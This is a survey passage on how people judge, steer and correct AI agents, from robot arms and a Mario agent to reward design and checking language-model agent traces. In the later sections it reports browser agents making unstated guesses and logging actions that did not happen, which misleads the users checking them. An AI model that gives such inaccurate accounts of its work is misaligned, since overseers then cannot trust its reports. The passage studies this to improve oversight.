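Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. To test for it, researchers usually describe a decision and its risks, then tell some people that it ended well and others that it ended badly. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, repeated a well-known example from 1988, in which a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation after weighing a stated risk of death. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision 1.66 on average if the patient lived and 0.88 if he died. In a later wave of the survey, the ratings were 1.64 and 1.04.

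The evidence about machines is much weaker. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) reanalysed two experiments in which a simulated robot gave safety advice during a search. People who made more correct choices about whether to follow the advice rated the robot higher for ability, benevolence and integrity, even after controlling for how often they followed it. Their own success may have affected their ratings, but neither experiment varied the outcome while keeping the robot's advice the same. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) discusses outcome bias as a possible influence on how people adjust their trust in automation, but the experiments it draws on are about human decisions.

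None of the agent studies in this section provides direct evidence of outcome bias. To test for it, researchers would have to show people the same agent making the same decision with different outcomes. For example, a robot could take the same turn in two videos, with a box falling into its path in only one. Sheidlower and colleagues showed successes and failures at random, but the robot also moved differently when it failed, so a lower opinion of it after a failure could be reasonable.

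People are often right to learn from outcomes. Suppose a viewer thinks a robot's success rate is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. After seeing it fail once, she should put the chance that the rate is 90% at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. But if she already knows from a thousand runs that it succeeds 90% of the time, one more failure should hardly change her opinion of it. People show outcome bias when they have been told the odds but still let the result sway their judgement.

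A replay tool could help keep the outcome from influencing how users judge a decision by asking for their judgement before showing the outcome. AAR/AI already pauses to ask users for a prediction, but it asks why the agent acted as it did only after they have seen the action. Khanna and colleagues also told all participants at the start that the agent would lose.

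## Letting users change what the agent does

Once the warehouse operator has an idea of why her robot hit the crate, she can steer the robot round the next crate herself, write a rule that makes it slow down near grey objects, or send it back for more training. Steering affects only the run in progress. A rule applies wherever its conditions hold, and retraining can alter the robot's behaviour in any situation, including ones it already handled well.

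The table arranges such interventions by the part of the agent they touch.

| What the user changes | What she sees | What the system changes | How far the change spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One movement | The robot or its camera picture | The movement it is about to make | This run only |
| A rule | A sentence with menus in it | The policy, in situations that fit the sentence | Every situation that fits |
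| Which features matter | A failed replay and a successful one | The training examples | Every variant of the feature |
| The reward | A few numbers | The whole policy, through retraining | Possibly everywhere |
| The policy's structure | A tree of yes-or-no tests | One part of the tree | Every situation that leads to that part |
| Units in the network | Keys that trigger movements | The output of a few units | Any situation, but only while the units are active |

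Typed instructions, such as those people gave the racing car in *InterPReT*, work much like rules. Users of language-model agents can also pause or edit these instructions.

### Steering a single movement

*Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for users to redirect a robot arm without retraining it. The arm had learned from demonstrations in a toy kitchen, 60 of putting a bowl in the microwave and 60 of putting it in the sink. It often had several sensible next moves and picked one at random. A user who wanted a different one could click on an object in the camera image or push the arm by hand.

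The policy plans a movement by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps until a plausible path is left. A click adds a pull towards the chosen point at each step. The pull reduces

ξ(τ, z) = (1/T) Σ_t ‖s_t − z‖,

the average distance between the T positions s_t on the path τ and the clicked point z. If the pull is too strong, the result is a path that the arm cannot carry out. The best of the methods tested therefore aims to choose each path with a probability proportional to

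p(τ) · e^(−ξ(τ, z)),

where p(τ) is the probability that the policy would have chosen it unaided.

Suppose the arm could go to the left-hand bowl, go to the right-hand bowl, or take a short cut that hits the microwave door. The policy gives these paths probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and their average distances from the user's click are 3, 1 and 0.5. Multiplying the policy's preferences by the user's sends the arm to the right-hand bowl 83% of the time and never into the door. A simpler method comes closer to adding the two preferences, which, with equal weights, would send the arm into the door about 30% of the time.

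| How the user steered | Robot attempted what she wanted | Robot's action succeeded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Click, simpler method | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Click, best method | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Pushing the arm | 89% | 37% | 30% |

MIT News presented a nudge as one of several simple ways to correct a robot. Nudging the arm was the most reliable way to change what it attempted, but the arm then usually failed, so nudging produced the wanted result slightly less often than leaving the arm alone. Wang and colleagues left a proper user study to future work, so these results describe the methods but give little evidence of how well laypeople would use them.

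Wang's thesis, *Steering Robots with Inference-Time Interactions* (2025), treats the trained policy as a fixed set of skills from which the user selects. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025; a VLA is a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements) states that such methods assume the robot can already produce a workable action but is bad at choosing it. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) argues that this view is too narrow and that real steering has to go beyond the actions the policy would produce anyway.

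Other recent work relies less on the user. *VLS* (2026) argues that feedback from people or vision-language models is usually too sparse to do more than accept or reject the robot's proposals. *VG-Steer* (2026) uses a recorded demonstration of a similar task for guidance.

A user can click on the right bowl without knowing why the robot was heading for the wrong one. The click doesn't change the policy, so the robot may well head for the wrong bowl again.

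### Rewriting a rule in Super Mario

A rule lasts longer, but its author has to say when it applies. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, built a tool for repairing an agent that plays a clone of Super Mario Bros. Suppose Mario keeps running into an enemy. The user proceeds as follows:

1. She pauses the game and rewinds to the frame where Mario should have done something else.
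2. She asks why he ran right, or why he didn't jump.
3. She reads an explanation, which gives two features of the situation, says how safe the action is and names the goal it serves.
4. She edits the explanation with drop-down menus, choosing the features that should trigger a new action, the action itself and its goal, such as killing an enemy.
5. She submits the fix and watches Mario try again.

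After she submits the fix and before Mario tries again, the system trains the agent for 5 to 30 seconds in a small practice level that fits her description. Mario starts with the action she suggested, then mostly follows his old policy. He has a 20% chance of taking a random action instead, and that chance rises by five percentage points each time he fails. The system rewards him only for achieving the goal she chose, and practice normally ends once he has done so three times. The system then copies the new behaviour to every situation with the features she selected.

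That last step saves the user a lot of work, but it can also spread a mistake. In one published example, Mario runs into an enemy when there are coins above him, and the repaired explanation mentions only the enemy's position. The fix could therefore also make him jump at an enemy when a platform is just overhead. Another of his faults was dying this way, because the platform cut his jump short.

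The explanations may not help a user choose the right features. The tool lists the two features that most often accompany the action in situations the agent values about equally, and these may have nothing to do with why the agent takes that action. Its answers to "why didn't" questions come closer to a cause, because the tool looks for a change that would make Mario take the action the user suggested. Users most often named this as the useful part of the comparisons.

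The study had 13 participants, all students or staff. None was an expert in reinforcement learning, although eight had a background in computer science. The agent playing Mario had learned on the game's original first level, and the researchers designed a new level that made it fail at three points. Mario ran into the enemy below the coins, died jumping under the platform, and jumped in circles endlessly in front of a trapped enemy. Twelve of the 13 participants got him to the end of the level. Fixing the three problems took about 25 minutes on average.

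Only eight participants made every change they wanted. The agent represents the game as a short list of features, including the nine squares around Mario, the position of the nearest enemy and whether there is a cliff nearby, and participants could not write rules about anything else.

### Does a successful repair show a correct diagnosis?

The users who repaired the Mario agent may not have known what caused its faults, since the researchers, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, weren't sure either. To find out, they trained eight new agents with different rewards, which took three to seven hours each. Two still had all three faults, and the other six had only the fault with the coins. They concluded that the coin fault probably came from the agent's inaccurate predictions of its actions' results and the other two from a badly specified reward, but users had fixed both kinds without having to tell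 them apart.

Suppose Mario runs into a pit. One user decides that Mario needs to jump at that spot, and tells him to jump there. Another decides that Mario doesn't react to pits, and tells him to jump before any pit. Each user then replays the level to check whether the fix worked.

| Test | "Jump at this spot" | "Jump before any pit" |
|---|---|---|
| The same level again | Clears the pit | Clears the pit |
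| A new level with the pit further along | Jumps too early, then falls in | Clears the pit |
| A new level with a low platform over the pit | Falls in, wherever the pit is | Jumps, hits the platform and falls in |

The two repairs produce identical runs in the original level, so replaying it cannot show which user understood the problem, but a level with the pit somewhere else shows this immediately. The third level shows that "before any pit" was too broad as well.

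Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's tool describes situations by their features rather than their place on the map, but a correction can still be too narrow. If a coin hangs over the pit and the user includes it in her description, her instruction to jump covers only pits with coins above them. The study didn't test the repaired agents on another level, so its results don't show how many of the 12 successful repairs were too narrow in this way.

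A repair can work on every new level even if the user's diagnosis is wrong. Suppose a user believes that the Mario agent falls into pits because it can't detect them, so she adds a rule that makes it jump before every pit. The rule would stop the falls even if the agent had always detected the pits but its training had penalised dying too little, and she would still believe her original diagnosis. To find her mistake, she would have to check how the agent handles other dangers, because too small a penalty would make it take risks with those too.

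Users may diagnose a problem correctly and still fail to repair it. Some participants who could not make all their changes may have known exactly what they wanted but had no menu for it.

A tool could prompt users to specify how widely a fix should apply. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi suggest letting them choose whether it applies everywhere or only in one place, mainly to stop fixes from conflicting. The tool could then generate one new level where the fix should change what Mario does and another where it shouldn't.

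### Telling the agent what to ignore

Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, ask users a narrower question, which is whether a feature ought to matter at all. Their example is a household robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when it meets a glass one. The user demonstrates the right movement once. The software then edits the scene, changing one feature after another, until it finds the smallest change that makes the robot act as she did. Formally, it minimises the number of edited features on the condition that

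|a_t^edited − a_t^user| < ε at every step t,

where the two terms are the robot's action in the edited scene and the user's action in the real one, and ε is a small tolerance.

Here the smallest change might be to make the mug ceramic. The user watches a replay of the robot succeeding with the ceramic mug and says whether the material should matter to the task. If she says no, the software copies her demonstration with the mug in every available material and retrains the robot on the copies. One of the simulated worlds in the study had 81 colours, so one demonstration could replace 81.

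Two of the twenty participants had worked with machine learning. For each of 12 tasks, participants first saw the failure alone and said what they thought had caused it. Then they saw the successful replay and answered again. Their second answers were significantly more accurate in all three simulated worlds (p < 0.001), most clearly in the one with the most features. But everyone saw the successful replay second, so some of the gain may have come from a second look at the same task.

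People also judged for themselves whether the feature mattered. When the task depended on it, as in "go to the blue object", they correctly refused to let the robot ignore it 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, they would have trained the robot to ignore something that mattered.

In a pilot study, five people tried to name the relevant features without seeing any successful replays, and none did better than chance. Two listed too many because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three listed too few. When told to have the robot put an object on a blue pan, they said the target's colour mattered but forgot its shape, because the target they saw was a pan and they didn't imagine it could be anything else. The user who orders a jump at one spot makes a similar mistake when she doesn't imagine that the pit could be anywhere else.

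More accurate answers also led to better retraining, though the researchers partly simulated this step. For each condition, they applied the right correction as often as people had answered correctly, and a random correction otherwise.

The method also needs a list of features and software that can edit them, and it can only teach a robot to *ignore* something. Every copy of the demonstration contains the same actions, which are right if only the mug's colour has changed but wrong if the mug has moved. If someone told such a system that the coin's position in CoinRun should not matter, it would train the agent to make the same moves wherever the coin was, which is the fault the agent already had.

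### Changing the reward

To teach the CoinRun agent to go for the coin, its makers would have to change what it trains on, and many people would start with the reward. A new reward can change everything the agent does, but the person writing it sees only a few numbers and has to guess how the agent will behave.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how well specialists do this. Their 30 participants were researchers and advanced students with experience of reinforcement learning. The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It was meant to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

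One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is never to eat, even though the numbers look reasonable as grades, because the agent maximises their sum over time. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way there. The walk to the food earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, about ten steps of eating earn 10, and the walk back, hungry and thirsty, loses 9. That totals 3.7 over 28 steps, whereas staying at the water and drinking would have earned 28 × 0.3 = 8.4.

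Of the 30 participants, 25 reasoned this way at some point, grading each state as good or bad. The final rewards favoured the right behaviour 83% of the time in the easiest layouts, where food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% of the time in the hardest. A participant who tested her agent on an easy layout could therefore have been satisfied with a reward that fails on a hard one.

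Participants also fitted their rewards to the learning algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues selected the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout. They then retrained agents on all of these participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, a discarded reward did much better than the final one with at least one of the algorithms. One participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm, while its replacement scored 1,031.

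The researchers call this overfitting, and a larger test without human participants suggests that it happens easily. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them, then changed the learning algorithm's setting for how much future rewards count. The new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order). Someone who adjusts a reward until the agent behaves well may therefore have learned more about the algorithm than about the task.

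The study provides no direct evidence about laypeople, but they would probably do no better. Booth and colleagues point out that Knox and Stone had found the same short-sighted grading when non-experts trained agents with feedback.

### Editing a teammate's decision tree

If the policy is readable, the user can change it directly and doesn't have to guess how her numbers will affect training. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) trained AI partners for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup together. Each partner's policy was a decision tree in which tests, such as whether a pot is ready, lead to a leaf, an end point that gives a probability for each action.

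Users could add or remove tests, change what a test checked, and change the actions and their probabilities. The software pruned the partners' policy trees to only two or three leaves. Trees this small are easy to read, but a single edit can change what the partner does in a large share of situations. Users could expand a tree to 16 leaves for finer control.

Fifty people aged 18 to 32 took part, ten in each of five groups, and played four rounds in each of two kitchens. One group could edit the partner's tree between rounds. In another, the partner retrained for five minutes on how the person had played, then showed its new tree. A third group saw a tree that never changed, and a fourth played with the same partner without seeing its tree. The last group played with a neural network that they could neither read nor change.

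In the kitchen where a barrier forced the cooks to pass things to each other, the neural network did significantly better than all the trees, and editing brought no clear advantage. In the other kitchen, the cooks could work separately, but mixed soups made together scored more. People who edited their trees did better there than those whose trees stayed fixed (p < 0.05), and did not differ significantly from the group with the neural network. In training, the network had scored 295 in this kitchen and the tree only 171.

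People benefited from being able to change the tree, while just seeing it made no measurable difference in either kitchen. In the second kitchen, people who already knew about decision trees improved more over the rounds. Ratings of the editor's usability averaged 58 but varied widely, from poor to good.

The fixed-tree groups had as much practice, so practice alone doesn't explain why the editors did better. But the study measured points for making soup, not what people understood. Editors could have raised their scores by trying changes until one worked, much as Booth and colleagues' participants did with rewards. No group came near the 408 points that two simple hand-written programs scored in the second kitchen by sharing ingredients.

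### Activating units inside the network

Most policies are neural networks with no readable decision tree. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) found a way to control such a network through its individual units, the small elements whose outputs combine to produce an action. They borrowed the idea from experiments in which neuroscientists made monkeys move by stimulating parts of their brains.

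The software first runs the trained agent for a few episodes, recording the output of every unit and measurements of the agent's movement such as its speed. It breaks each record down into fast and slow rhythms. For each kind of movement, it picks the unit whose rhythms match most closely, that is, the unit z with the smallest

D(z, s) = Σ (rhythm strength in z − rhythm strength in s)²,

where s is the movement and the sum covers all frequencies and moments.

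The software must also work out which way to push the unit. It compares the timing of the two records at their main frequency and calculates

ρ = 1 − 2|p|/π,

where p is the average gap between their phases. If the unit and the speed rise and fall together, p is 0 and ρ is 1, so raising the unit's output should make the car go faster. If one rises as the other falls, p is π and ρ is −1, so raising the output should slow the car down. When the user presses a key, the system replaces the unit's output with ρ times a chosen strength. The researchers usually set the strength by trying several values.

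They tested this on a simulated car that had learned to drive in light traffic. The test roads were new to it and had three times as many cars, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five people with driving licences helped it. The table gives the results for one of the learning algorithms.

| Who controlled the car | Reached the destination | Average collisions | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
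| The agent alone | 75% | 3.37 | 0 |
| The agent, with a person taking the wheel when needed | 92% | 0.32 | 31 |
| The agent, with a person activating units when needed | 95% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| A person alone | 95% | 0.47 | 406 |

With a few key presses per trip, the drivers got the car to its destination about as often as when they drove the whole way. A sample of five is too small for the slight differences to mean much, but the drivers did far less work. In another test, a four-legged robot that could not sense obstacles travelled about two and a half times as far through a simulated forest when a person steered it this way.

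The drivers did not need to know anything about the network, since the software had found the units and the researchers had assigned the keys. The drivers supplied the judgement the agent lacked, that it should slow down or move over. The agent learned nothing from this, and its own policy took over again when the activation ended.

Activating a unit can also have side effects. To make a two-legged robot do a backflip, the researchers activated units linked to its height, pitch and knee force. The two knees might then push with different force and make the robot roll, so the researchers sometimes had to activate another unit to cancel the roll. A user who had only a key for "jump" would see the roll but could not tell what caused it.

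### Do people who understand an agent correct it better?

People who understand an agent seem likely to correct it better, but few studies have measured both their understanding and the quality of their corrections. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) did so with a program that picked songs for personal radio stations. Users could correct it by rating songs, saying what was wrong with a song (such as being too mellow), or giving general guidelines, such as a preference for garage rock.

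Sixty-two people used it for five days, and only one of them said they were familiar with computer science. All of them learned how to operate the program. Thirty also had 15 minutes of training in how it worked, including how it decides that two artists are similar. On the first and last days everyone answered six questions about which correction would best achieve a given result. The researchers scored the answers as

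Σ correctness × confidence,

where correctness is 1 or −1 and confidence runs from 1 to 4. Someone who is fully confident throughout and gets four right and two wrong scores 16 − 8 = 8. Confident mistakes therefore cost more than hesitant ones.

The trained group had clearly more accurate mental models on both days, but the accuracy of people's models at the end did not predict their satisfaction with the music (p = 0.27). People whose models improved most over the five days were more likely to say that their corrections had been worth the effort (p = 0.041), although improvement explained only 7% of the differences between people. The link between improvement and satisfaction just missed significance (p = 0.053).

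In the trained group, people who improved more also used the controls for checking and correcting the program more (a correlation of 0.39). There was no such relationship in the untrained group. Kulesza and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding leads to better corrections, and not only the reverse. It could also mean that trained users learned more from each correction because they knew what to look for.

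Users also judged the results themselves. That makes sense for a radio station, because only the listener can say whether the music suits them. With a robot or a car, a user can be satisfied with a correction that fails in the next situation, so a similar study would have to test the corrected agent in situations the user had not seen.

The untrained users became more confident without becoming more accurate. Their confidence that they understood the program rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, while the trained group's went from 5.6 to 5.3. By the fifth day the two groups were about equally confident, so users' ratings of their own understanding no longer showed who understood the program.

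## Reading the record of a language-model agent

In a language-model agent, a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) decides what to do next by writing text. If a user asks for museum tickets, the agent might search the web, open the museum's site, choose a date and stop at the payment page. Companies now market such agents to people with no technical training. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites an online directory of more than 2,000 such agents.

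Language-model agents leave a trace, which is a written record of their reasoning, tool calls and results. A tool call is an instruction the model sends to another program, such as a web browser, and the result is what that program returns.

Unlike a video of a game agent, a trace includes reasons in plain English. The model wrote those reasons itself, so the trace may be a less reliable source than it looks. The table shows an invented extract from the trace of an agent working out whether a family would save money with annual passes to an aquarium.

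| Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "I'll look up ticket prices on the aquarium's website." | The model |
| Opens the ticket page | The software's log of tool calls |
| Adult prices for each day, but no youth price | The website |
| "A youth ticket costs about two-thirds as much as an adult one." | The model |
| "The family would save $85 a year." | The model |

The log entry and the website's text record what happened. The rest is the model's account, which includes a guess about the youth price. A user who reads only the final answer will not see that guess.

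Traces are also long and harder to skim than a video of Ms. Pac-Man, because some agents run for hours or days and add several entries at every step. The reasoning text may also leave out what led to an action, and users often see only part of that text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of the reasoning, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (LLM is short for large language model).

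Someone who concludes from a trace that an agent works properly assumes that the runs she has seen are typical of its use and that her confidence matches her accuracy. Viewers of game agents make the same assumptions.

### What first-time users make of the log

For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), Shome, Krishnan and Das watched 31 people use two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. None of the participants had used an AI agent before, though 20 used generative AI daily or almost daily. Each person had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn from a list of three: planning a short holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

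Manus showed a detailed log of its actions beside a live view of its screen and let people replay them. Some people ignored the log because they only cared about the result. Others wanted to follow it but couldn't pick out the important steps, because all the text looked alike and went by too fast. Others found it exhausting, and one complained, "It's just non-stop spewing". Another person couldn't tell whether "scrolling down" and "clicking element" were normal steps or signs that something had gone wrong.

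Operator showed much less text, and often gave no sign that it had failed. It would freeze without an error message, for instance when it tried to connect to online presentation software, which may have been blocking automated visitors. Many users didn't notice that anything had failed. Those who did blamed the website, their own computer's security settings or themselves, and some kept rewording their requests as if the agent had misunderstood them. Across both agents, 14 of the 31 people ran into at least one such error.

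Users still liked the agents, giving them average scores from 69 to 91 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. The lowest and highest scores were both for making slides, with Operator at 69 and Manus at 91. Shome and colleagues chose tasks they knew were simple and doable, and they suspect that novelty added to the enthusiasm. Their study shows how users get confused, but it did not measure how often users reached wrong conclusions about what an agent had done.

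Several participants wanted more control during a run. One asked for a pause button in case the agent went "off the rails", and another wanted a stop button.

### Following, rewinding, interrupting and approving

Researchers have built most of the more advanced controls for people like themselves. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for researchers and developers who run several agents at once. The tool draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. The user can open an activity feed, where reasoning, tool calls and results each look different, and a timeline of how long the agent spent on each part of its task. She can also type a message to interrupt and redirect the agent.

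Eight people used AgentGUI and a standard viewer to answer questions about traces from two machine-learning projects. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the standard viewer (p = 0.023). They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the standard viewer (p = 0.031), though a single score of 50% with the standard viewer accounts for some of that gap.

The questions were about facts, such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced, and the quiz told people where to look. It didn't test whether people could judge if the agent had done the job properly, which someone checking an agent's work also has to do. Zhao and colleagues also left tests of people steering an agent live to future work.

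A timeline is more useful if the user can go back and change something. Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues (2025), in *ARE*, describe a platform from Meta in which agents operate a simulated phone, with email, chat, a calendar and other apps. A developer can investigate a run as follows:

1. She opens a timeline of the agent's thoughts, tool calls and results.
2. She jumps back to an earlier event.
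3. She edits a thought or a tool call.
4. She replays the run from that point and sees what changes.

The simulation makes this possible because it logs every event and can restart from the same state. Suppose the agent has to forward a password that the user's mother sent by email, but it keeps searching the chat app. The developer could change one tool call so that the agent opens the email app. If the agent then forwards the password, its only mistake was searching the wrong app.

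The developer could test whether the reason stated in the agent's reasoning text affects what it does by replacing that reason with a different one and replaying the run. If the agent still does the same thing, the stated reason probably didn't matter much. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so she would have to replay each version several times to be sure.

This kind of rewinding depends on the simulation, since nobody can unsend a real email. But ordinary users might want it for steps they can undo. Four of the 12 people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wished they could return to a faulty step, change it and let the agent continue from there.

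Those participants were using Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser. It shows the user a plan she can edit before it starts, lets her take over the browser at any point, and asks for her approval before any action it can't reverse, such as a payment. Approval can prevent some expensive mistakes, but it does little about mistaken assumptions. For example, the agent can guess the price of a ticket without asking, because guessing is not an irreversible action. Some participants also wanted to be able to propose an alternative, rather than only accept or reject an action.

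| What the user can do | Example | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a timeline | AgentGUI | Eight people, whom its designers call a rather homogeneous group, looked up facts |
| Go back, edit a step and replay | ARE | None reported; the tool is for developers |
| Interrupt or take over | Magentic-UI, Operator | Technology workers used Magentic-UI, and first-time users tried Operator |
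| Approve a plan or an action | Magentic-UI | Technology workers only |

### Can people catch a browser agent's mistakes?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people check Magentic-UI's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents. People without that background would probably do worse.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out what a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plans and step in at any time. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended in a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 at the aquarium task.

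Some of the mistakes were easy to miss in the trace. In one run the log listed three items added to the cart. The cart held only two, but the participant believed the log. In six of the aquarium runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. One person saw that the agent wasn't on the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it".

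It was also hard to say what the right answer was. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the agent assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which only two people noticed. A user who doesn't know about the discount for residents won't look for it in the trace.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants judged two wrong answers and one right one with each kind of summary, and always had access to the full trace.

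| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with its own tasks, which may partly explain the differences. The participants' reasons are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's approach had looked sensible. "I could follow a similar process as it did", one explained. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get a wrong answer, for example by opening the correct page and misreading it. A flowchart mostly shows the plan, which is weak evidence that the answer is right.

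### Faster, more confident and no better at finding errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant passage and screenshot. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a red cross meant that something contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant that it was unclear whether the agent had met it. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met it.

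Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use a browser, so many redid the task themselves.

The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the spread of the scores:

g = J × (M_new − M_old) / SD.

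M_new and M_old are the average scores with the new and old displays, SD is the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical score lies from the average), and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

For example, when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 with the old display and 4.82 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 1.34 and the small-sample correction J was 0.96, so Hedges' g = 0.96 × 1.18 / 1.34 ≈ 0.85.

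| Measure | Old display | New display | g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

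Accuracy rose slightly because people mistakenly rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught the same number of wrong answers, 13 of 24, with each display.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old display, people who accepted an answer were much surer when it was right (5.05 on average) than when it was wrong (3.64), so a colleague could have treated their hesitation as a warning. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones, so hesitation no longer helped to identify wrong answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks caused this, as they were easy to see and sometimes wrong.

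The study had only 12 participants, so none of these results is firm. The intervals for overall accuracy, time and confidence all include zero, and the interval for confidence in wrong answers only just excludes it. Each participant also gave several answers, so the real uncertainty is larger than it looks. The overall effects seem to be based on each person's average, which varies less than single answers do, so they are not directly comparable with the effects for the smaller groups of answers.

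### Do a model's explanations help people predict it?

A user might learn more from a model's explanation of one answer if it helped her predict the model's other answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth tested whether explanations do this, using 28 volunteers and an older model, GPT-4. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. For instance, the first question might be whether all birds fly, and the second whether some birds do. In another phase they also saw the model's explanation of its first answer.

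With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% (guessing would get 50%), and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Each phase had about 700 predictions, so people got about 14 more right with explanations. Even if every prediction were independent, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

In Hong and Roth's tests with other language models in the role of the user, explanations raised prediction accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. Their conclusion that explanations consistently improve predictions fits these results but overstates the results for people. A company that tested its explanations only on language models could badly overestimate how much they help its customers.

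Explanations helped when they contained a rule that also covered the second question, but they could mislead when they contained a persuasive detail instead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. When the second question reversed an assumption in the first, such as by replacing a king with a president, people got 36% right without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

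The explanations made people much more confident but hardly any more accurate. Towers and colleagues found something similar with most explanations of Ms. Pac-Man agents.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

Palod and colleagues studied people who had to decide whether to believe an answer they couldn't check. They showed high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

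There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
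| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Because half of the answers were wrong, it is

false trust = A_wrong / (A_wrong + A_right),

where A_wrong and A_right are the rates at which people accepted wrong and right answers. For the group that saw both sides, that gives 46.9 / (46.9 + 67.7) = 40.9%.

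Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments really help people tell the difference. Their figures support this only in part. People accepted more wrong answers with a one-sided argument than with no explanation. The full reasoning did not increase acceptance of wrong answers, and it raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points. People who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4% of answers correctly, as did people who saw both sides. The rate of false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

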